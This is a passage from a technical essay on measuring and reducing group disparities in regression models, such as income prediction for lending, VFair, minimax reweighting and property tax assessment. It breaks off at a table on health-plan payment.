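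The measure, Intersectional Divergence (ID), uses a relevance score between 0 and 1 for every possible true outcome. For each threshold t, the gap is the highest group MSE minus the lowest, computed only on people whose outcomes have a relevance of at least t. ID is the average of these gaps over all thresholds. Suppose half of each group earns a high income, with relevance 1, and the rest have relevance 0. If group 1 has an MSE of 150 on high incomes and 50 on the others, and group 2 has 50 on high incomes and 150 on the others, both groups have an overall MSE of 100. But at every threshold above zero, only the high incomes count and the gap is 100, so ID is 100.

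Germino and colleagues ranked 13 regressors on four datasets, with 20 random splits of each. They used three fairness metrics: the gap in mean absolute error, the KS gap in predictions, and ID. The table shows the average rank of five of the regressors, where 1 would be the fairest. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees, and IDBoost is their version of it, trained to reduce ID.

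| Regressor | Gap in average error | KS gap | ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, trained on MSE | 6.3 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Separate XGBoost for each group | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| Fair features with nearest neighbour | 9.5 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| IDBoost, half weight on accuracy | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| IDBoost, no weight on accuracy | 8.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The metrics ranked the regressors differently. The nearest-neighbour method was the fairest of all 13 by the KS gap and the least fair by ID. When the regressors are ordered by average rank, the orders for ID and the gap in average error have a correlation of 0.71, but the order for the KS gap correlates negatively with both (−0.10 with ID and −0.42 with the gap in average error). Even the two error-based metrics differed on the second version of IDBoost, which came second by ID and eleventh by the gap in average error.

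A useless model can have a KS gap of zero. On the law school data, one version of XGBoost had one even though its predictions of students' grade averages were typically off by about 30 points. Low gaps in average error can be misleading too. On the crime data, a method that limits group losses had half the gap of ordinary XGBoost (0.03 against 0.06) but ten times the MSE.

IDBoost was designed for ID, so its good results on that metric are expected. The relevance scores came from a statistical rule that gives extreme outcomes high relevance, and nobody judged which errors did more harm. ID also compares the highest and lowest group at every threshold, so it has the same upward bias as the MUD. The bias is worst at high thresholds, where few people remain. A lender that tried ID should base the relevance scores on how it uses the predictions, for example by giving most weight to incomes near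 its cutoff.

### When the data describe the wrong thing

None of these remedies helps if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the one that matters. Suppose the lender's model predicts recorded incomes with no systematic error and a loss of 50 in each group. If everyone in group 2 also earns 10 in unrecorded cash, the loss against true income is 50 in group 1 and 50 + 10² = 150 in group 2. The lender would report a gap of zero when the real gap is 100. Similarly, if hospitals spend less on equally sick patients in one group, a model that accurately predicts health costs will understate that group's needs.

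In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) stress that nobody can detect such errors from the recorded data alone, without knowing how the bias arose. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. The lender could verify the incomes of a few hundred people in each group. If that is impossible, it should at least state what it assumes about the records.

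A related problem is that the data may leave some people out. For example, a lender may know outcomes only for applicants it approved. According to Pfohl and colleagues, the best predictions remain valid for everyone if approval depended only on features the model uses. They may not be valid for everyone if approval also depended on the outcome, for instance because loan officers knew something about applicants' incomes that is not in the files.

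Pfohl and colleagues consider equal performance an unreliable sign of fairness even when the data are perfect, because groups contain different mixes of people. Suppose the loss is 40 for salaried applicants and 160 for self-employed applicants in both groups. If 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are salaried, the group losses are 64 and 112. If the lender reweights both groups so that 60% are salaried, both losses become 88. The whole gap comes from the mix of occupations, and better data on self-employed people would narrow it. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting these weighted comparisons beside the ordinary ones. Their theory covers yes-or-no outcomes, but reweighting works for any loss. The weighted losses should not replace the ordinary ones, because members of group 2 still get worse predictions on average.

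### The lender's loss and the applicant's benefit

A lower loss does not always leave a person better off, so *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) replaces loss with a benefit that rises with the prediction, such as f(X) − Y or f(X)/Y. If two people each earn 50 and the model predicts 60 for one and 40 for the other, their losses are equal, but their benefits under f(X)/Y are 1.2 and 0.8.

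Heidari and colleagues judge a model by the average of benefit raised to a power between 0 and 1, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with little. In one of their examples, a model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The second is less equal but scores higher, because four people gain and the fifth loses only 0.02. A lender could raise the score just by overpredicting everyone's income, so they minimise the ordinary loss while requiring a minimum score.

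Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, make a similar criticism of metrics for yes-or-no decisions. They assign each combination of decision and outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and compare the groups' average utilities. Suppose a college admits 80% of applicants from both groups, but admitted students from one group are 20 percentage points less likely to finish. If a degree is worth 170,000 dollars and every other outcome is worth nothing, the groups' average benefits differ by 170,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 27,200 dollars, even though the equal admission rates satisfy demographic parity. If students who drop out also owe 60,000 dollars, the difference is 36,800 dollars.

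Fadina and Schmidt's main theorem shows that however small the differences in probabilities are, some set of utilities makes the difference in average utility arbitrarily large. They also prove that a limit on the stakes limits this difference, and real stakes have limits. We therefore need to know the stakes to judge whether a difference in probabilities is small.

Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example contains a mistake. A bank approves 80% of each group, and 95% of approved borrowers repay in the first group but 90% in the second, which leaves the second group $6,000 worse off on average. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that approving 60% of the second group would make the groups equal. Their calculation keeps the share who are approved and repay at 72%, which is impossible when only 60% are approved. With their utilities and a 90% repayment rate, the bank would have to raise approvals in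 the second group from 80% to about 86% to make the groups equal.

The same approach works for regression if the lender replaces squared loss with an estimate of harm. Suppose credit limits are 10,000 dollars too high for everyone in group 1 and 10,000 dollars too low for everyone in group 2. If each 1,000 dollars of excess credit costs a borrower 20 dollars through debts that are hard to repay, and each 1,000 dollars of missing credit costs 50 dollars through more expensive borrowing elsewhere, the average harm is 200 dollars in group 1 and 500 dollars in group 2. If each 1,000 dollars of excess credit costs 80 dollars instead, the average harm in group 1 rises to 800 dollars, and group 1 is worse off. The predictions and outcomes are the same in both cases, so the lender has to learn these costs from borrowers.

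### What to report

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should document their choices, because some of them affect the results. For the lender, the core of a report could be a table like this one, with incomes in thousands of dollars and invented figures:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 900 | 100 |
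| Variance of incomes | 100 | 400 |
| MSE (95% interval) | 30 (27 to 33) | 100 (73 to 127) |
| R² | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average signed error | +1 | −4 |
| Median absolute error | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Absolute error exceeded by one person in ten | 9.0 | 16.5 |

The gap in MSE is 70, with an interval from about 40 to 100, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. The model underpredicts group 2's incomes by 4,000 dollars on average, which accounts for 16 of that group's loss of 100.

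The text around the table should contain:

- how the lender recorded incomes in each group, and whose incomes are missing;
- what it does with the predictions, and whether a high or a low error harms the applicant;
- every grouping it examined, including those without a gap;
- the losses in the income range where its decisions change, and after reweighting the groups to the same mix of applicants;
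- each group's loss under a simple baseline and under the model without fairness constraints, so that readers can check for levelling down.

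## Regressors trained to narrow differences in group loss

A lender that finds a real gap between its group losses and can't collect better data can still change how it trains the model. If it knows each past applicant's group, it can give more weight to the group with the higher loss. The adversarial method of Chi and colleagues also needs this information. Without it, the lender can only use individual applicants' losses, which are a much poorer guide.

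### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

In the earlier example, two equally large groups share a linear model with one feature, work experience. One extra unit of experience raises income by 4 in group 1 and by 8 in group 2. If the noise floors are 20 and 28, a shared coefficient c gives group losses of 20 + (c − 4)² and 28 + (c − 8)². Ordinary training gives c = 6, with losses of 24 and 32.

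Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, reduce the highest group loss by retraining with new weights. Each group g starts with a weight λ_g equal to its share of the population. In every round, the algorithm trains the regressor that minimises Σ λ_g R_g(f), where R_g(f) is the loss in group g, and then updates the weights:

λ_g ← λ_g · exp(η R_g(f)).

The step size η controls how fast the weights change. With η = 0.1, the first update multiplies group 1's weight by e^2.4 and group 2's by e^3.2, so group 2's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 69%. The best coefficient is the weighted average of 4 and 8, which is now 6.76. The losses are now 1.9 apart, so the second update changes the weights less.

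| | Weight on group 2 | Coefficient | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50% | 6.00 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| After one update | 69% | 6.76 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 28.6 |
| After two updates | 73% | 6.92 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 28.8 |
| Minimax solution | 75% | 7.00 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

The losses become equal here only because the groups' noise floors are fairly close. If group 2's noise floor were 48, its weight would keep rising until the coefficient reached 8, where the loss would be 36 for group 1 and 48 for group 2. The algorithm would then stop improving, because no coefficient gives group 2 a lower loss.

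Diana and colleagues prove their guarantee for a predictor that picks a model at random from all rounds for each prediction. If losses lie between 0 and 1, ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest of K group losses within ε of its minimum. For two groups, this is 35 rounds for ε = 0.1 and about 3,500 for ε = 0.01.

Under squared loss, the lender can avoid random predictions by averaging the models' outputs. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, so no group does worse. Han and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and convex classes of models such as linear regression, a single model can reach any efficient combination of group losses that a random mixture can.

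The lender can use the same updates for other fairness rules by replacing each group's loss with its regret, or with the share of the possible improvement that the group still lacks. Minimax regret would keep the coefficient at 6. Relative improvement over a baseline that predicts the mean for everyone would lower it to 5.33, at which both groups get 89% of their possible improvement. Both rules require the lender to first estimate each group's lowest achievable loss.

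### A limit on each group's loss

To enforce bounded group loss, Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty to the overall loss for every group:

overall loss + Σ λ_a (R_a(f) − ζ_a),

where ζ_a is the limit for group a. While the penalties λ_a are fixed, the limits are constants and do not affect which model is best. The problem is then ordinary training in which each member of group a has the weight 1/n + λ_a/n_a, with n people in total and n_a in the group. The lender doesn't need the grid of cutoffs that parity required.

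After each round, the algorithm adds η(R_a(f) − ζ_a) to a running score θ_a and sets

λ_a = B exp(θ_a) / (1 + Σ_b exp(θ_b)),

where B limits the total penalty. A group above its limit gets a growing penalty, while the penalty for a group well below its limit shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the lender sets a limit of 30 for both groups in the example. Group 2 meets it only if c is at least 6.59, and the lowest overall loss within the limit is at this value, with group losses of 26.7 and 30. Group 2's penalty settles at 0.41 and group 1's at zero, so each member of group 2 counts 1.83 times as much as a member of group 1. If the limit were 28.5, no coefficient would satisfy it, and the algorithm would detect this and return no model.

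The guarantee has the same form as the one for parity, so it is also weakest for small minorities.

Diana and colleagues solve the same problem with a simpler update, which raises or lowers each penalty in proportion to R_g(f) − ζ and never lets it fall below zero. Their worst-case bound on the number of rounds is much larger, at 270,400 for two groups and ε = 0.1, but practical training probably needs far fewer. On crime data, they varied the limit to trace the trade-off between the highest group loss and the overall loss. The curve was convex, so early reductions in the highest group loss raised the overall loss less than later reductions of the same size.

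### Tests with known groups

Agarwal and colleagues' 2019 experiments covered only demographic parity, so the evidence for reweighting comes from later work. Diana and colleagues trained linear models on 1,594 US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. After many rounds of training, the highest group MSE was slightly under 0.02. Three groups had nearly equal losses, and mostly white communities had a slightly lower loss. The paper gives a starting MSE of 0.3 for mostly Black communities, which is probably a misprint. Crime rates in this dataset usually run from 0 to 1, so predicting 0.5 for every community would give an MSE of at most 0.25.

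These results are on the training data. Diana and colleagues also used a larger dataset of hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. They held out a quarter of it and found that group losses on the held-out data were almost the same as in training.

On the bike data, requiring equal losses instead of minimax only raised the losses for winter and autumn to the minimax level, which helped no other season. In a classification test on COMPAS, the highest group error rate was about 0.325 under minimax, while requiring equality gave every group an error rate of 0.38 to 0.39. Equality is also harder to compute because it can require negative weights on group losses, which reward errors in the best-served group. The weighted squared loss is then no longer convex, and ordinary least squares cannot find the best model.

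Flexible models can also fit the training data so closely that differences between groups appear only on new data. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a standard toolkit to train a decision tree on the Adult data with equal true positive rates. The tree fitted the training data perfectly, so the rates were equal there, but they differed by 8.8 percentage points on test data. Choosing group cutoffs on held-out data reduced the gap to 1.1 points. A regressor that memorises its training data would likewise have a loss near zero for every group, leaving almost no difference for the weight updates to correct. The lender should therefore compute the losses for the updates on people who were not in the training data.

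*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) shows that adding a fairness penalty to ordinary training can produce an inefficient model, meaning that another model could lower one group's loss without raising the other's. In three samples of US employment data, the penalty led to clearly inefficient classifiers. The paper's method, BADR, trains on a weighted sum of group losses and adjusts only the weights to improve a chosen fairness measure, which keeps the result efficient under mild conditions. In the earlier table of candidate regressors, minimising the MUD in this way would select F instead of the constant 65 and so avoid levelling down.

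Tanji and colleagues also state that minimax solutions are always efficient when the group losses are convex, but this requires a stronger condition, such as strict convexity. Suppose one feature is always zero in group 2, so its coefficient affects only group 1. If group 2 has the higher loss, minimax does not determine this coefficient, and the lender again has to break the tie by overall loss.

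### Training without knowing the groups

Lenders often don't know which groups people belong to. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that EU data protection law restricts collecting data on racial and ethnic origin, and that job applicants may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination.

**Distributionally robust optimisation.** DRO protects every possible group that makes up at least a share α of the population. As Wang and colleagues present it, the method minimises

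C √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η

over both the model and the threshold η, which here is a loss level instead of a step size. ℓ is one person's loss, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The constant C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1) is 1.7 for α = 0.5 and 12.8 for α = 0.1, so protecting smaller groups puts more emphasis on high losses.

People with losses below η have no influence on the next training step, and the others are weighted by how far their losses exceed η. If four applicants have losses of 10, 40, 100 and 250 and η is 90, the fourth gets 94% of the weight. That applicant may belong to the worst-served group, but may also have an unusual income or a typing error in their file. The survey warns that such methods can be highly sensitive to outliers. In regression, they also give more weight to groups with a high noise floor, where it may achieve little.

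This focus on individuals can explain why DRO produced a uniform regressor on the law school data. The DRO objective is at least as large as the average loss of the worst-predicted share α of people, whoever they are. The objective is exactly 0.25 for a uniform regressor, while ordinary training had an average loss of 0.129. If α is 0.2 and the worst-predicted fifth of people account for more than 39% of the total loss under ordinary training, their average loss exceeds 0.25, so the uniform regressor has a lower objective than the ordinary one.

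**Adversarial reweighting.** A second network assigns each person a weight to maximize the weighted loss, while the model is trained to minimize it. The network uses only people's features and outcomes, so it can pick out only groups that are identifiable from them, whereas DRO can pick out any set of people. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) calls it a hypothesis that the method can learn demographic information from features and labels. If group 2 cannot be distinguished by its features or outcomes, the method cannot help it.

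### How VFair works

VFair, the method from Wang and colleagues, takes the idea of protecting unknown groups to its limit. If everyone had the same loss, every possible group would have the same average loss. VFair therefore looks for the smallest spread of individual losses among models with the lowest average loss:

minimise √Var[ℓ] subject to E[ℓ] ≤ δ,

where δ is the lowest average loss that any available model achieves. The constraint is meant to exclude uniform regressors.

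Finding all the models that satisfy the constraint would be very expensive, so VFair changes the training steps instead. Let μ be the average loss, σ the standard deviation of the losses, and ∇μ and ∇σ their gradients, the directions in which they increase fastest. Each step changes the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ − γ(λ∇μ + ∇σ),

where γ is the step size and λ is the larger of two values:

- **λ₁ = 1 − (∇μ · ∇σ)/‖∇μ‖²** protects the average loss. Suppose ∇μ = (2, 0) and ∇σ = (−1, 3), so reducing the spread would partly undo the progress on the average. Then λ₁ = 1.5, and the combined direction is (2, 3). The step moves along ∇μ exactly as far as ordinary training would and uses the other dimension to reduce the spread.
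- **λ₂ = μ/σ** prevents negative weights, which could make training unstable.

The protection of the average loss holds only for very small steps, so a step of ordinary size can still raise it slightly.

VFair can also be written as a way of weighting people. The combined gradient gives person i the weight

w_i = λ + (ℓ_i − μ)/σ.

Suppose three applicants have losses of 10, 40 and 100, so μ = 50 and σ = 37.4. With λ = λ₂ = 1.34, their weights are 0.27, 1.07 and 2.67. If λ₁ were larger, for example 3, the weights would be 1.93, 2.73 and 4.34, which is closer to ordinary training. (One inequality in the paper's derivation of λ₂ points the wrong way, but the conclusion is correct because losses cannot be negative.)

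When λ = λ₂, the weight simplifies to w_i = ℓ_i/σ, so each person counts in proportion to their loss. Training then moves in the same direction as minimising the average squared loss, which is the average fourth power of the error when the loss is squared error. If 80% of people with the same file have the label 1, minimising squared error gives a prediction of 0.80, while minimising the fourth power gives 0.61. Using λ₂ alone would therefore make VFair pull predictions towards one half.

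Wang and colleagues tested each part of λ separately. The table shows the overall MSE, followed by the MUD.

| | Law school | COMPAS | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.129 / 0.073 | 0.231 / 0.025 | 0.412 / 1.066 |
| λ = 1 throughout | 0.242 / 0.004 | 0.249 / 0.002 | 0.406 / 1.056 |
| λ₁ only | 0.129 / 0.066 | 0.248 / 0.002 | 0.449 / 0.966 |
| λ₂ only | 0.174 / 0.037 | 0.232 / 0.009 | 0.413 / 1.042 |
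| Full VFair | 0.130 / 0.066 | 0.232 / 0.009 | 0.412 / 1.045 |

Only the full version keeps the MSE close to its ordinary level on all three datasets. The law school result for λ₂ fits the fourth-power explanation. On the crime data, λ₁ alone achieved a larger reduction in the gap, 9%, but also raised the MSE by 9%.

Training takes about twice as long as usual, 678 seconds instead of 349 on the law school data.

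### What the spread of losses implies for groups

Wang and colleagues justify VFair with a theorem that the MUD is at most a constant times σ. But the constant in their proof is N√(N(N − 1)/2) for a sample of N people. It exceeds 700,000 for a sample of 1,000, and the bound gets looser as the sample grows.

A much better bound follows from splitting the variance. For two groups with population shares p and 1 − p, losses R₁ and R₂, and variances V₁ and V₂ of the individual losses within them,

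σ² = pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ + p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)².

The first two terms cannot be negative, so

|R₁ − R₂| ≤ σ/√(p(1 − p)).

The gap is at most 2σ if the groups are equally large, 3.3σ if one makes up 10% of the population, and 10σ if it makes up 1%. VFair's basic idea is therefore sound for large groups, but a small spread guarantees little for small minorities.

The bigger difficulty is that noise prevents individual losses from being equal, even when the regressor is perfect. Suppose a regressor predicts the mean income for every file, and true incomes vary around it normally with variance s². The average loss is s². The average fourth power of a normal error is 3s⁴, so the variance of the losses is 3s⁴ − s⁴ = 2s⁴. With a noise variance of 100, the losses have a standard deviation of 141, the figure used earlier to calculate sampling noise.

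Most of this spread is variation within groups. If two equally large groups have noise floors of 25 and 100, a perfect regressor has a σ of 110. The bound on the gap is then 219, but the actual gap is 75. The difference between the groups accounts for only 12% of the variance in losses. A method that reduces σ may therefore leave the group gap almost unchanged.

VFair's constraint also leaves few predictors to choose from. Under squared loss, if a class of models contains the Bayes regressor, only the Bayes regressor's predictions have the minimum average loss. With unlimited data and no tolerance for a higher loss, VFair would thus give the same predictions as ordinary training. Any improvement has to come from limited data, imperfect training or some tolerance. There can be room for improvement in practice, because many versions of a neural network may fit a small dataset about equally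 well.

### Results on five datasets

Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks on tabular data and a network for faces on AgeDB, and averaged the results over ten runs. VFair had no access to groups during training. They divided the crime data into 16 groups by four attributes, AgeDB by gender, and the other datasets by sex and race. The labels in Adult, law school and COMPAS are 0 or 1, while crime rates and ages are continuous.

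| Dataset | MSE, ordinary → VFair | Highest group loss | MUD | Change in MUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1137 → 0.1149 | 0.1434 → 0.1424 | 0.1083 → 0.0992 | −8% |
| Law school | 0.1288 → 0.1295 | 0.1975 → 0.1908 | 0.0733 → 0.0663 | −10% |
| COMPAS | 0.2308 → 0.2315 | 0.2449 → 0.2383 | 0.0250 → 0.0093 | −63% |
| Crime | 0.4115 → 0.4117 | 1.0972 → 1.0640 | 1.0656 → 1.0454 | −2% |
| AgeDB | 0.0425 → 0.0357 | 0.0432 → 0.0363 | 0.0015 → 0.0012 | −20% |

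The overall loss hardly rose on any dataset, and the highest group loss fell on all of them. The overall loss stayed stable partly because Wang and colleagues reported each method at the point in training where its loss was closest to the ordinary model's.

The alternatives did worse. DRO produced a uniform regressor on both the COMPAS and law school data, and it more than doubled both the MSE and the MUD on the crime data. Adversarial reweighting gave almost the same results as ordinary training on the law school and crime data.

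On COMPAS, where the improvement was large, the labels are 0 and 1, so a prediction of 0.5 + d has a loss of 0.25 − d + d² if the label is 1 and 0.25 + d + d² if it is 0. Losses can be nearly equal for everyone only if d is close to zero. VFair reduced the variance of the losses from 0.0323 to 0.0047, which implies that its predictions were typically about 0.07 from one half, compared with about 0.2 after ordinary training. VFair therefore moved a long way towards the uniform regressor. The MSE may have stayed the same because ordinary training had made the predictions too extreme and VFair made them too cautious.

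This route is not available for continuous outcomes, and the evidence for VFair on them is weak. On the crime data, the reduction is about the size of its standard error across the ten runs. On AgeDB, it is even smaller relative to its standard error, although the overall loss also fell. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the crime groups are extremely small and that the AgeDB groups had similar losses from the start. Both explanations are reasonable, but there is still no continuous dataset on which VFair clearly narrowed a substantial gap.

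### Is regression the easier case?

Wang and colleagues conclude that fairness without harm and without group information is achievable in regression but not in classification. They base this partly on the same three binary datasets, which they also used for classification with accuracy as the measure:

| Dataset | Change in loss gap | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Change in accuracy gap | p-value for accuracy gap |
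|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −8% | 16.1 → 15.7 | −3% | 0.24 |
| Law school | −10% | 12.1 → 11.0 | −9% | 0.32 |
| COMPAS | −63% | 7.2 → 6.3 | −13% | 0.10 |

None of the changes in accuracy gaps is statistically significant. But both tests use the same people and labels, so they contrast training losses with measures of utility, not binary with continuous outcomes. On the law school data, the loss and accuracy gaps shrank by nearly the same percentage. Only the change in the loss gap was significant, because that gap varied less between runs. Its standard deviation was about 2% of its size, compared with about 20% for the accuracy gap.

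VFair also moved few scores across the cutoff. Its classifications matched the ordinary model's for 97% of people in the Adult data and 96% in the law school data, so accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that error-based measures are more consistent with the training loss. This supports the narrower conclusion that VFair works better when the evaluation uses the kind of loss it was trained on.

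A further test divided people into 4, 10 or 20 random groups, and VFair nearly always had the smallest disparity. But random groups have the same expected loss, so the measured gaps are sampling noise, which is proportional to σ. The test therefore mostly confirms that VFair reduces σ. Puzzlingly, with 20 random groups on COMPAS, the loss of the worst-off group was almost always higher under VFair than under the other two methods, even though VFair had the lowest overall loss and the smallest disparity.

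VFair can help in classification too. On CelebA, a large set of face photographs, it reduced the gap between groups in F1 score (a measure that ignores correct negative predictions) from 19.4 to 14.4 points, though without a significance test. A minimax method that used group labels narrowed gaps more. On COMPAS, it reduced the accuracy gap to 2.2 points, compared with 6.3 for VFair, at nearly the same accuracy. On the law school data, it reduced the gap to 9.9 points but lowered accuracy from about 85.5% to 82.7%.

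Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of VFair, and later work has mostly taken other approaches. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains several classifiers without group labels. It counts how many people satisfy two conditions, rationality and envy-freeness, which usually mean that people do no worse than with a shared model and would not prefer another group's model. Its method outperformed a simple clustering method in most cases on five real datasets, but the paper reports the settings that gave the best fairness result on each dataset, so the figures are probably optimistic. BADR covers regression, which this method does not, but it requires group labels. A lender that predicts incomes and can learn the groups of even some past applicants should probably use that information to check its model, because a small spread of losses would not show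 whether the model serves the groups equally well.

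## Property valuation, tax audits and organ offers

Institutions use predicted numbers in different ways, so different errors do harm. A tax assessor charges every owner the same percentage of a predicted house price, while a tax authority may rank people by a prediction and audit only those at the top.

### Property tax

If a county raises a fixed sum in property tax and divides it in proportion to its valuations, valuing every house 10% too high changes nobody's bill. Owners pay more than their share when the county overvalues their house by a larger percentage than other houses. The relevant number is therefore the valuation-to-sale ratio, r, the predicted value divided by the sale price.

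Valuations are regressive when these ratios fall as prices rise, because owners of cheap houses then pay tax on a larger share of their home's value. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the effective tax rate in 2018 was nearly twice as high for the cheapest homes as for the most expensive, according to Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023). Low-income homeowners of colour were the most likely to face higher rates. The assessor's office has since adopted machine learning. A University of Chicago evaluation found much less regressivity in assessments from 2019 to 2024, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025). Underassessments persist, according to The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025).

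Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, worked with the assessor's office on the regressivity of its current type of model. Their main measure is price-related bias (PRB), a slope that assessors already use. If m is the median ratio and V is a house's estimated market value, PRB comes from the regression

(r − m)/m = a + PRB · log₂(V / median V).

A PRB of −0.088 means that the ratio falls by 8.8% of the median ratio each time the value doubles. Suppose the median house is worth 400,000 dollars, the median ratio is 1, and every ratio follows this pattern exactly. The county then values a 200,000-dollar house at 217,600 and an 800,000-dollar house at 729,600, so the owner of the cheaper house pays 19% more tax per dollar of value. With a PRB of −0.045, the difference is 9%. The preferred range in professional guidance is −0.05 to 0.05.

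V is the average of the sale price and the prediction, after dividing the prediction by m. Using only the sale price would exaggerate regressivity, because a bargain both lowers the price and raises the ratio.

A model with a PRB near zero can still be inaccurate. On sales held out from training, a linear model had a PRB of only −0.016, but its average error was about 90,000 dollars. The county uses LightGBM, a type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On the same sales, a LightGBM model had a lower average error, about 76,000 dollars, but a PRB of −0.091.

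**Two penalties.** Acevedo Villena and colleagues kept the LightGBM model but changed its training objective. Let y be the logarithm of the sale price, ȳ its mean, and e = log r the error in the predicted logarithm. Ordinary training minimises the average of e².

- The Direct penalty adds (ρ/2)C², where C is the covariance between e and y, and ρ sets the strength. If cheap houses have high ratios, C is negative. The penalty then pushes valuations down for houses below the typical price and up for houses above it.
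- The Surrogate penalty gives each sale a weight of 1 + ρ(y − ȳ)². With ρ = 1, a house at half or twice the typical price counts about 1.5 times as much as a house at the typical price, and one at a quarter or four times that price counts 2.9 times as much.

The Surrogate's extra term, the average of e²(y − ȳ)², is never smaller than C², so making the term small also makes the covariance C small. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in C, but every error increases the Surrogate's term.

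**Design and results.** The data cover 382,897 sales from 2016 to 2024 and 26,641 from 2025. Acevedo Villena and colleagues first trained on the oldest 90% of the 2016–2024 sales and tested on the rest. They then retrained on all of those sales and tested on the 2025 sales. The table compares penalties whose strength they chose on the earlier sales, using a rule that balances accuracy against regressivity.

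| | No penalty | Direct | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRB, held-out sales | −0.088 | −0.062 | −0.045 |
| PRB, 2025 sales | −0.103 | −0.075 | −0.062 |
| R² in dollars, held-out sales | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.897 |
| R² in dollars, 2025 sales | 0.904 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
| Root mean squared error in log price, held-out sales | 0.289 | 0.290 | 0.298 |
| Root mean squared error in log price, 2025 sales | 0.279 | 0.278 | 0.284 |

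The Surrogate reduced PRB by 49% on the held-out sales and by 39% on the 2025 sales. R² rose slightly, but the error in log price rose by 3.1% and 1.7%. The log-price error matters more for tax because tax depends on relative errors. Part of the gain in R² came from a change in the overall level of the valuations, and the gain shrank or reversed when Acevedo Villena and colleagues adjusted for that level.

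The correction is also incomplete. With the Surrogate at this strength, the cheapest thirtieth of the held-out houses still had a median ratio of 1.53.

The assessor's office has added only the Direct penalty to its public valuation software, which reduced PRB by 30% and 27%. A simpler correction, stretching the finished model's log predictions by 2.7% around the average log price, did nearly as well. It reduced PRB by 25% and 21.5%, compared with 26% and 24% for a slightly weaker Direct penalty. But removing the whole slope between log ratio and log price on the validation data required a stretch of 16%, which lowered R² on the held-out sales from 0.893 to 0.806.

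In eight other counties, both penalties reduced PRB everywhere. The log-price error rose in every county, by as much as 11% under the Surrogate.

**What the slope measures.** Even the Bayes regressor looks regressive when the features do not fully determine the price. Write f\* for its prediction of the log price y. Acevedo Villena and colleagues show that

Cov(f\* − y, y) = Var(f\*) − Var(y) = −E[Var(y | X)].

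Dividing by Var(y) gives the slope of the log ratio against the log price. This slope is the negative of the share of variance in log prices that the features don't explain. If the features explain 90% of the variance, the slope is −0.1, and the ratio falls by about 7% each time the price doubles.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from luck in bargaining. A house that sells cheaply for this reason is not worth less, so its owner is not really overtaxed. But if the price is low because of damage that the county has not recorded, the owner is overtaxed. Sale prices alone do not distinguish the two cases, and neither do the penalties. Better records would help in the second case, and Acevedo Villena and colleagues cite evidence that extra information can improve both accuracy and equity.

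The groups here are price levels. Demographic parity between them would be absurd, because it would require cheap and expensive houses to have the same valuations. The penalties do not use race or any other protected attribute, so a smaller PRB does not guarantee equal ratios for Black and white owners of similarly priced houses.

The effect on tax bills is also unknown, because the tests used a Python version of the county's workflow and did not measure changes in issued assessments. Appeals later change the valuations too, and *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2026) describes how appeal decisions shift the tax burden between owners.

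### Health-plan payment

Under risk adjustment, a US health insurer receives more money for members with higher predicted costs. Errors for individual members hardly matter to the insurer because they largely balance out, but a systematic error for a recognisable group does not. If predictions for a group are 2,000 dollars too low on average, a plan with 10,000 members from that group loses 20 million dollars a year. The insurer then has a reason to deter these people from joining, for instance by covering their drugs poorly. The error that harms patients is therefore the average underprediction for their group, measured in dollars.

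In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) measure group fairness by net compensation, the average of predicted minus actual spending in a group. They also report the predictive ratio, the group's total predicted spending divided by its total actual spending. They reject equal predictions across groups as a goal because many groups whose spending is underpredicted cost much more than other people.

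Their data cover 100,000 people with private insurance. Those with a mental health or substance use disorder cost an average of 11,520 dollars a year, compared with 5,880 for the others. Ordinary least squares, the method behind current payment formulas, underpaid insurers by 1,872 dollars for each member of this group. One likely reason is that 13.8% of the sample had such a diagnosis, but the standard condition categories would have identified only 2.6%.

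Zink and Rose compared several remedies. The simplest minimises the usual squared error but requires the group's average prediction to equal its average spending. Another adds a penalty proportional to the group's average underpayment, and a third penalises the squared difference in average error between the group and everyone else.

| | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, others | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
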